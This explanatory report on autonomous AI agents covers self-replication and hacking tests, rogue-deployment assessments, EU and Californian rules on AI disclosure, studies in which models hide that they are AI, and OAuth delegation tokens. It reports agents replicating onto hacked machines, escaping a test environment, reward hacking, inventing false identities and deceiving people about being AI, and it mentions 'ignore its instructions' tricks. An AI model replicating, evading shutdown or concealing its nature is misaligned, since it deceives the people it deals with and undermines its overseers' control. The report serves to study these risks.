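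Two tests published in 2026 focus on the copying. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, told 21 model variants to keep a service on a computer cluster available while an automatic process kept shutting down the running copies. The process would also shut down any new copy in the same deployment, so the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process did not touch. Eighteen of the 21 variants started an extra copy in at least some runs, but only seven ever completed the move, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 70% of the time. Several kept adding copies to the original deployment. These were older models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The task was also easy in one respect, because the agent already had permission to use the cluster and did not have to pay for it.

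In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested whether an agent could break into a vulnerable computer on an isolated network and install a working model there, with a copy of its own software and instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The Decoder reports about 5% for Opus 4, a model from May 2025. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, reached 33% on a single data-centre graphics chip. The copies could then attack further machines in the same way.

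The 81% figure needs careful interpretation because Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights. The researchers had them install Qwen instead. A Claude agent that succeeded had set up a different and probably weaker model to carry on with the same instructions, rather than copying itself. This still gets around one off-switch, because Anthropic could cut off the first agent but would have no control over the second.

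In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies on it had conflicting results. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the jump that Palisade measured. They also argue that really convincing evidence may be unobtainable, because it would require an experiment under realistic conditions that no responsible researcher could run.

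### Able to, but inclined to?

In the Palisade test, researchers instructed the agents to replicate. In Shanghai, researchers told the agents to keep a service running, and the agents replicated as a result. Such tests measure what an agent can do when given a task, but not whether it would replicate unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by December 2025, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents. This is moderately reassuring, but as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions about its own alignment tests, observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

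An agent's inclinations also depend on its training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later simulated parts of that attack. None of the eight production models it tried attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored attacked it in 38% of runs.

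An agent could also take the fourth route without any wish to survive. A careless instruction to keep a service online whatever happens might be enough, and a criminal could give that instruction on purpose. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control by itself, and they are probably right that criminal use will come first. But the owner of a hacked computer may find it difficult to tell the two apart, and a criminal who starts a chain of copies may be no better able to recall them than anyone else.

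### Could somebody always switch it off?

Many people think it is misleading to say that agents are "going rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Ahmed's *'Going rogue'* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of Anthropic's incidents that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed argues that such language suits the companies, because people who believe that agents act for themselves will stop asking who built and deployed them.

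Seth is about half right. Anthropic did prompt the agents to break into something, and set no limits on where. But nobody told them to attack those particular companies, and the research model carried on after its assigned target had gone. The sceptics' stronger argument is that every agent in the cases above ran on a machine that somebody could have shut down, and none is known to have outlasted a serious attempt to stop it.

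METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The companies could redact what they had shared, and could have withdrawn without anyone being told. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the models it tested are now several releases old.

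The known cases also reflect a selection effect, because they came to light when an operator searched its transcripts, received an alert or came forward. To Shambaugh, an agent with no operator would have looked just like MJ Rathbun did before its operator wrote to him. The fact that every known agent had an off-switch is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, although nobody has produced an example of an agent without one.

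The sceptical reply is weakest for openly downloadable models. Anthropic can stop serving Claude to an agent, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot shut off copies that other people have downloaded. AISI notes that others can also remove such a model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. In 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with the hacking skills of Mythos 5 by early 2027.

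Who can stop an agent on a downloaded model depends on where it is running. If it is on a rented server, the hosting company can stop it as quickly as it could stop any other customer. If it is on the operator's own computer, only the operator or an authority with the power to seize the machine can stop it. If it is on a hacked computer, the owner can stop it, but has to notice it first. Even the small model in Palisade's test needed an expensive kind of chip that few people have at home, and whoever pays for one may well notice a stranger using it. But each owner can remove only the copy on their own machine, and has no way of knowing how many others there are.

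## Must an agent say that it is an AI, and does it?

Somebody has to notice that an agent is an agent before anyone can complain about it or have it shut down. The simplest remedy is to tell the people it deals with that it is an AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required this of nearly every AI system that converses with people, and California has several narrower laws. But when researchers asked widely used models directly whether they were AI, some said so less than one time in ten, and one sentence from an operator was enough to stop even the models that disclosed it most often.

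### The European rule

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out the European duty. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. That may be the company that trained the model or a firm that built a product on somebody else's. The Act calls a person or organisation that uses the system a deployer, which is roughly the same as an operator.

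The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published two weeks before the duty took effect, include a paragraph on agents. An agent falls under the rule if it can interact with the person instructing it, or with anyone else, while it carries out a task. The Commission's examples include managing correspondence, and its list of covered systems includes coding agents. The rule applies even if the human doesn't speak first, so an email from Paul Harmon to the volunteer would count, although the volunteer never asked for it and has never been a customer of the bakeries.

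The Commission suggests an AI label at the top of such an email. A sentence in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or a vague word like "assistant" would not be enough. One clear notice at first contact will usually do, but the system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused.

In the Commission's view, an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. This adds a lot to Article 50, which mentions only the fact that people are interacting with an AI system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider could reasonably disagree. MJ Rathbun's account identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, which comes close to satisfying Article 50, but it fell well short of the guidelines because it gave no hint of who was running it.

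Providers don't have to disclose that a system is an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly, limiting it to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", and treats a human profile picture as a reason for doubt. A code-review chatbot that only professional programmers can use would qualify, because they don't expect to find a human there. Paul Harmon would not qualify, because the volunteer expects to deal with humans on GitHub. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The guidelines mention an AI undercover agent, so European police could in principle run an agent like Lena Brandt without disclosing that it is an AI.

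The duty also does not apply if a person properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it. A freelancer who reads each of Harmon's emails and then sends it personally need not mention AI, but one who could have stepped in but did not must make sure the email is labelled.

It is less clear who has to comply when the agent is home-made. Suppose the freelancer built Paul Harmon from a rented model and free agent software. The model's developer is not responsible for disclosure under Article 50, because the Article applies to finished systems and not to models. Nor is the software's publisher, if it published only a component. That leaves the freelancer, who assembled the agent and put it to work. The Commission counts organisations that build a system for their own use as providers, and the freelancer seems much like them. The Act exempts people who deploy AI for purely personal purposes, but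 it does not exempt providers on that ground, so a hobbyist has a duty to disclose only if assembling an agent makes one a provider. The rule is four months old, and it is too early to predict how regulators will settle this.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses it is whichever is lower, so a freelancer who turns over €60,000 a year would risk at most €1,800. Anybody with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. The authority then has to find the provider, which is easy if it is Google and very hard if it is the unidentified operator of MJ Rathbun.

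### California's narrower laws

California's BOT Act took effect on 1 July 2019, and the law firm Perkins Coie described it as the first law of its kind in the United States. It defines a bot as an automated online account where none or almost none of the actions or posts come from a person. The main clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids using a bot with the intent to mislead another person about its artificial identity. The clause applies only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to make a sale or influence a vote, and it exempts anyone who discloses the bot.

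Little of this applies to an unattended agent. Paul Harmon isn't selling anything or campaigning for anyone. The accounts miraholt31 and Lena Brandt did mislead people about what they were and what the code contained, but the aim was to get malware accepted. Laws against hacking may still apply. The BOT Act also requires that a person intend the deception, and nobody at AISI intended to deceive Demir, since the agent made up the names on its own.

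In 2025 California's legislature considered a much wider rule. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) summarises the bill as requiring bots to disclose what they were before interacting with a person, answer truthfully when asked, and otherwise avoid passing themselves off as human. The bill would have covered Paul Harmon. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) lists it as held in committee that August.

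The governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) regulates customer service at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as a human, and they must clearly disclose that it is not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. If a customer asks for a human, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case.

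This law defines a customer as someone living in California, as determined by the address on their account. A stranger who gets an unexpected email has no account, so the law doesn't protect them. The California Senate's *AB 1609* analysis notes that the state has a similar disclosure duty for companion chatbots, which people use for company or romance. That duty also protects only the people who use the product.

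The European rule is the only one of these four that clearly protects the volunteer. The Californian laws all depend on an existing dealing, such as a purchase, an election or a support call, and an agent that writes to strangers about software bugs has no such dealing with them. The European duty had not yet taken effect when MJ Rathbun and miraholt31 were active, so none of the four could have helped Shambaugh or Demir.

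### What agent products do by default

Staufer and colleagues checked whether the 30 products in their index disclosed by default, to users or third parties, that they were AI. They found no documentation of such disclosure for 21 of the products.

Some of the 21 agents may disclose that they are AI even though their makers have not documented it. The researchers read public documents and tried some interfaces, but they did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page gives a cut-off date of 31 December 2025, seven months before Article 50 took effect, so some companies may have changed their products since. The finding is good evidence that most of the companies did not think disclosure was worth advertising.

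Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally left disclosure to those businesses. That may not work well in Europe now, because a provider stays responsible no matter who uses the system. The platform could argue that a business becomes the provider when it builds an agent on the platform and puts its own name on it. Either way, the small firm at the end of the supply chain may be the last to learn of the duty to disclose.

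Six of the 30 products imitated people by identifying themselves to websites with text like that of an ordinary Chrome browser and connecting from home or local internet addresses. The maker of Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Of the 30 products, only ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that sites could check where they came from.

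Perplexity has defended Comet's conduct on the web by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". The comparison is partly right, because a person may send an assistant to shop for them. But a human assistant who phoned a supplier would normally say whose assistant they were.

### What models answer when someone asks

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how six text models reply when asked whether they are human, something a company's documents don't reveal. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and one from DeepSeek. The study used 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", and 35 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. It ran every combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 exchanges per model. For the two models that could also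 process speech, it put the questions in six synthetic voices.

There were four kinds of system prompt. The first told the model to be a helpful assistant. The second gave it a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. The third added an instruction never to break character, and the fourth added an instruction never to admit to being an AI.

As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. With a persona, most of the text models did so less than 50% of the time, and even less often when ordered to stay in character. When explicitly ordered to conceal that they were AI, every text model disclosed it in less than 1.5% of exchanges. Adding an instruction before the operator's that told the model always to disclose when asked still left disclosure below 25%.

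The persona result may be the most important one for agents, because a name and a short biography are what goes into a persona file. The freelancer who typed in Paul Harmon's age and interests may only have wanted to make the emails friendlier. The agent could still end up dodging the question half the time, without anyone having decided to deceive the volunteer.

The experiment was limited to English and to single-question conversations. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, although its grades agreed closely with human grades on a sample.

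AISI's follow-up, *REALITYTEST* (2026), used questions from the public instead of the machine-generated ones in that experiment. The researchers first surveyed 503 people in the UK, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. They then described such situations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what each would say next to find out which they were dealing with. They collected 3,152 written and spoken replies in five languages.

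Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 11% requested something that an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call, and 3% tried known tricks for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its instructions and supply a pancake recipe. The remaining 37% did not probe. Some of these came from people who misunderstood the task and wrote things like "I would ask if it was an AI", so the true share of direct questions is a little higher than 31%. But the researchers had told everyone to find out what they were talking to, whereas in ordinary life the question often doesn't occur to people and would sometimes be rude. Participants asked directly less often in the dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence.

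The researchers then asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions. Each model played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and had no instructions about whether to disclose that it was an AI. Text models disclosed it between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and Google's models were near the bottom. OpenAI's results varied widely, with 86% for GPT-5.1 and 13% for GPT-4o. Models disclosed less often in scenarios built around scams and other deception, where disclosure matters most, than in customer service.

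The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% versus 18% in text, and 37% versus 10% in speech). Rephrasing the question after an evasive answer is therefore probably worthwhile.

The researchers also varied the instructions for the three best models in each medium. These models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of exchanges when they had no role to play, and in 52% to 78% when they had one. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" reduced the rate to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% to under 5%.

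The Commission's standard requires a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature, so even 92% falls short. This does not mean that the models' developers broke the law. The duty applies to finished systems, to which a company can add a label that the bare model lacks, and the researchers collected their questions in April 2026, before the duty applied. The models are also several releases old, and both studies tested them in conversation, not as agents with mailboxes and hours of prior work. When the researchers tried longer conversations, of up to 20 turns, some models disclosed more and others less, depending on the subject, so it is hard to guess what a model would do at the end of a 34-hour session.

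### Can people tell without being told?

Disclosure matters because the evidence is that people mostly can't recognise an AI by themselves. Gausen and colleagues cite experiments by Jones and Bergen in which language models passed the Turing test, where a judge converses with a machine and decides whether it is human. They also cite Levin and colleagues, who found that even experienced academic reviewers struggled to tell abstracts written by ChatGPT from those written by people. *REALITYTEST* cites an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated voices only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

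All of this research dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer models are probably no easier to spot. Judges in a Turing test also know that they may be talking to a machine. Demir had no such warning, and he took miraholt31 for a human even though its code did not fool him.

An agent's pattern of activity can reveal that it is an AI more clearly than its writing does, as when MJ Rathbun was active for 59 hours without a break. But the pattern shows up only afterwards, and an operator could hide it by scheduling the agent to stop at night.

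Gausen and colleagues warn that people who constantly risk meeting an undetectable AI may become suspicious by default, which is tiring. Their suspicion is also hard on the humans they suspect. A newcomer to GitHub who writes stilted English and is accused of being a bot cannot easily prove otherwise.

### In the model or on the label?

Disclosure can come from a label on the interface, hidden marks in the content, or the model's own answers. Gausen and colleagues want all three but argue mainly for the last, and would require the model to disclose only when someone asks directly. That way, people in doubt can always check, and reminders don't interrupt people who enjoy talking to an AI character.

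The researchers argue against relying on labels because whoever deploys the system can leave them off. A fraudster certainly will, and an honest company may forget to label one of the many places where its chatbot appears. A phone call has no screen to put a label on. People also stop noticing labels, and the researchers point out that those used by Claude and Character.AI, a site for conversing with AI characters, are in small print. Training the model to answer that it is an AI would build the disclosure into every deployment.

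Gausen and colleagues call disclosure the only mechanism that deployers cannot remove by themselves, but their own experiment shows that a deployer can remove it by typing a sentence. Their argument is good, but it depends on a kind of model that does not exist yet. They acknowledge the gap and propose ways to close it, such as rewarding honest answers during training, training the model on attempts to suppress them, and adding filters that catch evasive replies. Developers already use these methods for other safeguards, so some improvement is reasonable to expect. However, an operator can still retrain an open-weight model to stop disclosing. The researchers also considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always make a model identify itself, but they rejected it, partly because attackers would know exactly which response to remove.

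The researchers concede that the label has one great advantage in that it reaches people who would never think to ask, and *REALITYTEST* suggests that most people wouldn't.

Neither approach works well for an agent that writes to strangers. It works through interfaces belonging to GitHub or a mail provider, so the company that built it has nowhere to put a badge. The volunteer who receives an ordinary email from Paul about delivery dates has no reason to ask whether Paul is human. The most useful measure is probably for the agent's software to add a line of disclosure to every outgoing message, whatever the model has written. Careless operators would leave the line in, and they probably outnumber the determined ones who would delete it. A model that answers honestly is a useful second defence against the determined operators, though it helps only people who ask.

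Hidden marks could eventually help people recognise AI-generated messages. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a machine-readable form, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied even to systems that were on the market before August. A mail provider could in theory check for the mark and warn the recipient. Without such a service, the volunteer would have to know that the mark might be there and find a tool to read it.

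### An AI with no name behind it

Both AISI studies counted a reply like "I'm an AI" as a complete success. That was enough for their purposes, but such a reply wouldn't tell the volunteer whom to contact. Neither study tested whether a model would name the person running it, which a model can hardly do unless somebody has told it who that is. When MJ Rathbun tried to name its operator, the information it gave led back to its own account.

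California has long had a disclosure rule for recorded phone messages. According to the California Assembly's *AB 410* analysis, a company may play one only after a live person has given the business's name, address and telephone number and asked whether the recipient consents to hear it. The BOT Act has no equivalent requirement. AB 1609 comes closer because it requires that customers who ask for a human be able to reach one, and that human at least works for the company responsible.

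Under the AI Act, businesses that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. When that exception applies, the European Commission wants the responsible person's identity and contact details to be easy to find. Articles that no human has checked can carry the label without naming anyone responsible, even though readers are most likely to need to complain about these articles.

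The Commission also demands that agents disclose on whose behalf they act. In this example, Harmon would have to give the volunteer the bakery owner's name, because she is the principal. It would not have to name the freelancer, who is the person who can switch Harmon off.

The name might also be false. An email doesn't prove that its sender works for the person it mentions, and an agent that uses an invented name like Lena Brandt could also invent an employer. The Commission recommends that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way as far as feasible. It points to the EU's digital identity wallets, which can hold electronic attestations of who an agent is and what someone has authorised it to do.

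## How can an agent's acts be tied to the person who authorised them?

Anyone can send an email that claims to come from Alice's agent, so the recipient needs confirmation from a party they already trust. On the web, that is usually a login service, such as the one behind a "Sign in with Google" button. The service can issue a signed token that identifies both Alice and her agent and limits what the agent may do. Programmers have connected ordinary software this way for years, and it works well when one agent deals with one site and both use the same login service. It works less well when agents pass work to other agents, and it cannot establish that Alice wanted what the agent did.

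### Acting as Alice or for Alice

Most such tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a family of open standards that let a program use part of someone's account without knowing the password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation.

An agent can impersonate Alice without having her password. The login service can give it a token that identifies only her, and that might expire after an hour, work only once, or cover only hotel bookings. These limits make the token safer than a password, which would let the agent do everything Alice can do, perhaps including changing the password. But the travel site's records will still show only Alice. The login service may have a record of the agent's involvement that an investigator could check, but the standard doesn't require anyone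 to keep one.

A delegation token identifies both Alice and the agent. The site can then treat them differently, for example by letting Alice, but not the agent, change her home address. If a booking goes wrong, the site's records show which of them made it.

The technical difference between delegation and impersonation is small. A program that requests a new token must present a subject token, which represents Alice, and may add an actor token, which represents the agent. If a company's programmer leaves out the actor token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation. Even when the program supplies both tokens, the login service decides whether the new token will identify both Alice and the agent.

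Paul Harmon's GitHub account fits neither description. Jones and colleagues note that neither applies when someone acts directly on their own behalf, and Harmon's requests look that way to GitHub because nothing in them refers to the freelancer or the bakery owner.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose Alice needs a hotel for a conference. She tells her agent, the planner, to spend no more than £600. The planner compares hotels, then hands the booking task to a second agent, the booker, which another company runs. The booker reserves the room on a travel site. To keep things simple, assume everyone uses the same login service.

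Alice signs in to the login service and approves the planner. The service can record her approval in the `may_act` field of her token, which lists who may act for her. At 14:00 the planner sends the service Alice's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. The service checks both, confirms that the planner is the agent Alice approved, and returns a new token for use with the booker.

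The planner passes the task and this token to the booker. The booker can't use the token at the travel site, because it is valid only for requests to the booker. So the booker takes it back to the login service and exchanges it for a token that the travel site will accept. The two tokens might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Token the planner uses | Token the booker uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Whose authority it is | Alice | Alice |
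| `act` (actor) | Who is using that authority | Planner | Booker, with the planner nested inside |
| `aud` (audience) | Where the token works | Booker | Travel site |
| `scope` | What it permits | Search for and book hotels | Book hotels |
| `exp` (expiry) | When it stops working | 15:00 | 14:10 |

The nesting in the second token looks like this:

```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "booker",
  "act": { "sub": "planner" }
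}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. If the booker called a third agent, that agent would become the outermost actor, with the booker and the planner nested inside it.

The second token permits less than the first, because the booker does not need to search. Otsuka and colleagues treat it as the defining constraint on delegation that each handover must narrow the permission. The token exchange standard leaves this narrowing to the login service's policy. A careless request can also grant more permission than anyone intended. When a token covers several sites, all its permissions apply at every site, so a planner that requests "search" and "book" for three sites can book at all three, even if Alice wanted it only to search two of them.

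A scope is an awkward way to express the £600 limit, because it is a list of words that each service defines for itself. NIST points to an extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions and could express "hotels, up to £600". Even then, the travel site can check only the bookings that it handles. If the booker reserves a £500 room there and another £500 room on a different site, each booking is within the limit, but together they exceed it. A payment card with a £600 cap would keep a running total across both sites without any new standard.

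Some of Alice's wishes are harder to put into a token. Tobin South and colleagues address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), which proposes a framework for people to delegate authority to agents, limit what the agents may do, and keep a clear chain of accountability. The framework adds credentials for agents to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. It also includes a method for translating plain-language instructions into access rules that a computer can enforce and a person can audit. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents the paper as part of its Loyal Agents project with Consumer Reports.

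"No more than £600" is easy to translate into a rule, but "somewhere quiet" is harder, and a bad translation would give the agent a valid token that authorises the wrong thing. Alice could at least read the rule before approving it, whereas she cannot inspect how a model will interpret her words halfway through a task.

### What the travel site can check

The travel site uses the login service's public key to check the signature, which shows that the service issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. It then checks that the token is meant for this site, hasn't expired and covers hotel bookings. The site now has good evidence that the request uses Alice's authority and that the booker is the current actor.

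The entry for the planner is less useful, because the standard requires the site to ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. If the travel site had banned the planner for making hundreds of false reservations, the planner could still make requests through the booker, and the site would have to allow them if everything else was in order. The nested entry might still help someone reconstruct how a booking came about after a dispute.

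A delegation token can contain quite a lot of information about who authorised a request and what they permitted, but it doesn't show the travel site whether the booker is an AI. The actor field contains an identifier, which could equally belong to a human assistant or an ordinary program. In the standard's example, the actor is an administrator. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal, says that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors by type.

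The site also can't be certain that the booker sent the request, since a thief can use an ordinary token too. A thief may also be able to exchange a stolen token for more tokens if the login service doesn't check who is making the exchange. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces this risk by tying the token to a secret key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. In September, NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

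### Longer chains

Alice's example is easy because a single login service issued both tokens. If the booker's company uses a different service, that service's operator has to decide whether to trust the first service's information about Alice and the planner, and the travel site's operator has to decide whether to trust either service. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one handover well but lacks a way to manage several. They regard the lack of a standard for verifying longer chains as the central gap in accountability for agents.

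Engineers from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and two other companies are trying to fill this gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the token exchange standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain they form. It defines six versions of an actor chain, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether the parties only declare it or also verify it. This is also a draft, and may change or be dropped.

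A company might prefer the shorter disclosures to keep its suppliers private, and Alice may have her own reasons to prefer them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single party to the booking needs all of that information, but if every request carries the same identifier for the traveller, several companies could put it together. This worry is reasonable, and the standard partly addresses it by letting a token refer to Alice by a pseudonym. The travel site could then confirm that someone with an account at the login service had authorised the booking, without knowing who. The login service would still know, and the hotel would probably want her name.

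In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, the non-profit that maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper on these problems, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). It covers the tools available for securing today's agents and the problems that remain. Its use cases include agents that act too fast for anyone to approve each step, carry on working when their user is absent, recruit other agents, or act for several people at once. The tokens described above don't fit the last case, because their subject field has room for only one person. If the planner booked rooms for Alice and a colleague from a shared budget, the token would have to either leave one of them out or list a group, which wouldn't record who agreed.

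Otsuka and colleagues credit the OpenID Foundation with recognising how impersonation damages accountability, but they have doubts about its remedy, in which the service contacts the user separately and waits for approval, for example through a prompt on a phone. They argue that people cannot answer as fast as autonomous agents generate requests. This is a fair objection for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, but it matters less for Alice, who could easily approve one hotel.

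### Taking the permission back

To revoke the permission, Alice opens her settings at the login service and removes the planner. The service will then refuse to issue it any new tokens, but this may not cancel the tokens already in use. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between them, so cancelling the planner's token need not cancel the booker's, though some services do pass the cancellation on.

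If Alice changes her mind at 14:05, the booker may therefore be able to use its token for another five minutes. The travel site could prevent this by checking with the login service before accepting each token, but that would slow every request slightly and give the login service a detailed record of where Alice's agents shop. A solution with less overhead is to issue tokens that expire quickly. One of the standard's examples lasts 60 seconds.

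Short-lived access tokens suit a hotel booking better than a task that takes a week. For longer jobs, the login service can issue a refresh token, which lets the agent keep collecting new access tokens while its user is away. Alice would have to cancel the refresh token as well. Refresh tokens also make it easier to forget about an agent. A forgotten Paul Harmon could use one to renew its own access indefinitely, unless the permission had an end date. A crude safeguard would be to make the freelancer sign in and renew the permission every three months, so that Harmon would lose access within three months of being forgotten, even if nobody noticed a problem.

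Revocation only affects later actions. It doesn't cancel the room, refund the money or remove Alice's passport details from the booker's memory.

### What a key proves

The login service must recognise the planner before it can name the planner in a token. Programs usually identify themselves with a pair of cryptographic keys. The planner keeps one key private and uses it to sign a message. The login service checks the signature with the matching public key, and a valid signature shows that the sender controls the private key.

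Large companies run too many programs for staff to hand out keys by hand. Many automate the job with SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which gives an identity to each workload, meaning a particular running copy of a program. When the planner starts, the system checks things about it from outside, such as its machine and cloud account, and issues a short-lived certificate if they are as expected. No one has to save a password in a file, where it might leak. If the planner's operator runs a thousand copies, each can have its own certificate, so the records can show which copy made Alice's booking.

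Otsuka and colleagues observe that SPIFFE "authenticates the container and not the content". The certificate is evidence that an approved program is running in an approved place, but the agent's behaviour depends on things that can change while the certificate stays valid. The operator can switch models, somebody can edit the persona file, or hidden text on a hotel's website can temporarily redirect the planner. The certificate's key will also work for a different program if someone copies it to another machine.

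An operator could base an agent's identity on a digital fingerprint of the model and its instructions, which would reveal any change to either. But even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would then give the agent a new identity. An operator who rents a model also couldn't fingerprint it, because the model file stays on the developer's servers.

The people who write these standards haven't settled what they are identifying. Flanagan, who attended the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body responsible for OAuth, reports that engineers there discussed how loosely they had treated the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If an agent creates a sub-agent for part of a task, it isn't obvious whether the site receiving the request needs to know about the parent, the child, both, or just the permission.

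### Proving who is at the controls

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system. It starts from the same weakness, that a key does not show who is operating an agent or what code the agent is running. The paper argues that every agent should have an identifiable human or organisation behind it because software has no legal standing of its own.

In one design, a user registers a biometric, such as a fingerprint, with the agent, which checks it before letting anyone operate the agent. An approved institution confirms that the user is a real person. A blockchain, a shared public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, then records that the agent belongs to this verified person, without publishing the person's name.

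The agent's identifier is a fingerprint of its program. When the agent contacts the travel site, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the site confirm that a computation ran correctly without seeing its private inputs. The proof shows that the program now running is the one Alice registered and that the operator passed the biometric check. The agent also sends a signed credential stating what Alice has permitted.

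Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that a recipient can verify a proof in milliseconds. Their system would detect an operator secretly replacing the agent's program, which an ordinary key would not. It would do much less against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction on a hotel's website leaves the program unchanged and the proof valid. A proof about the program on Alice's computer also doesn't cover a model running on a developer's servers, where most agents' decisions are made.

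Alice can give her fingerprint only when she is present, but the planner is meant to work without her. If it runs overnight, her fingerprint can prove that she started it, but no biometric can establish whether she would have agreed to the booking the planner made at three in the morning.

### When an agent takes orders from the wrong person

All these systems assume that the agent is following instructions from the right person. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested that assumption in *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), using six OpenClaw agents, two on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download. Each agent had its own virtual machine, access to the chat service Discord, and a human owner who controlled its settings. The agents also handled their own email. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. Most were "non-owners",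 with no authority over the agent they were talking to.

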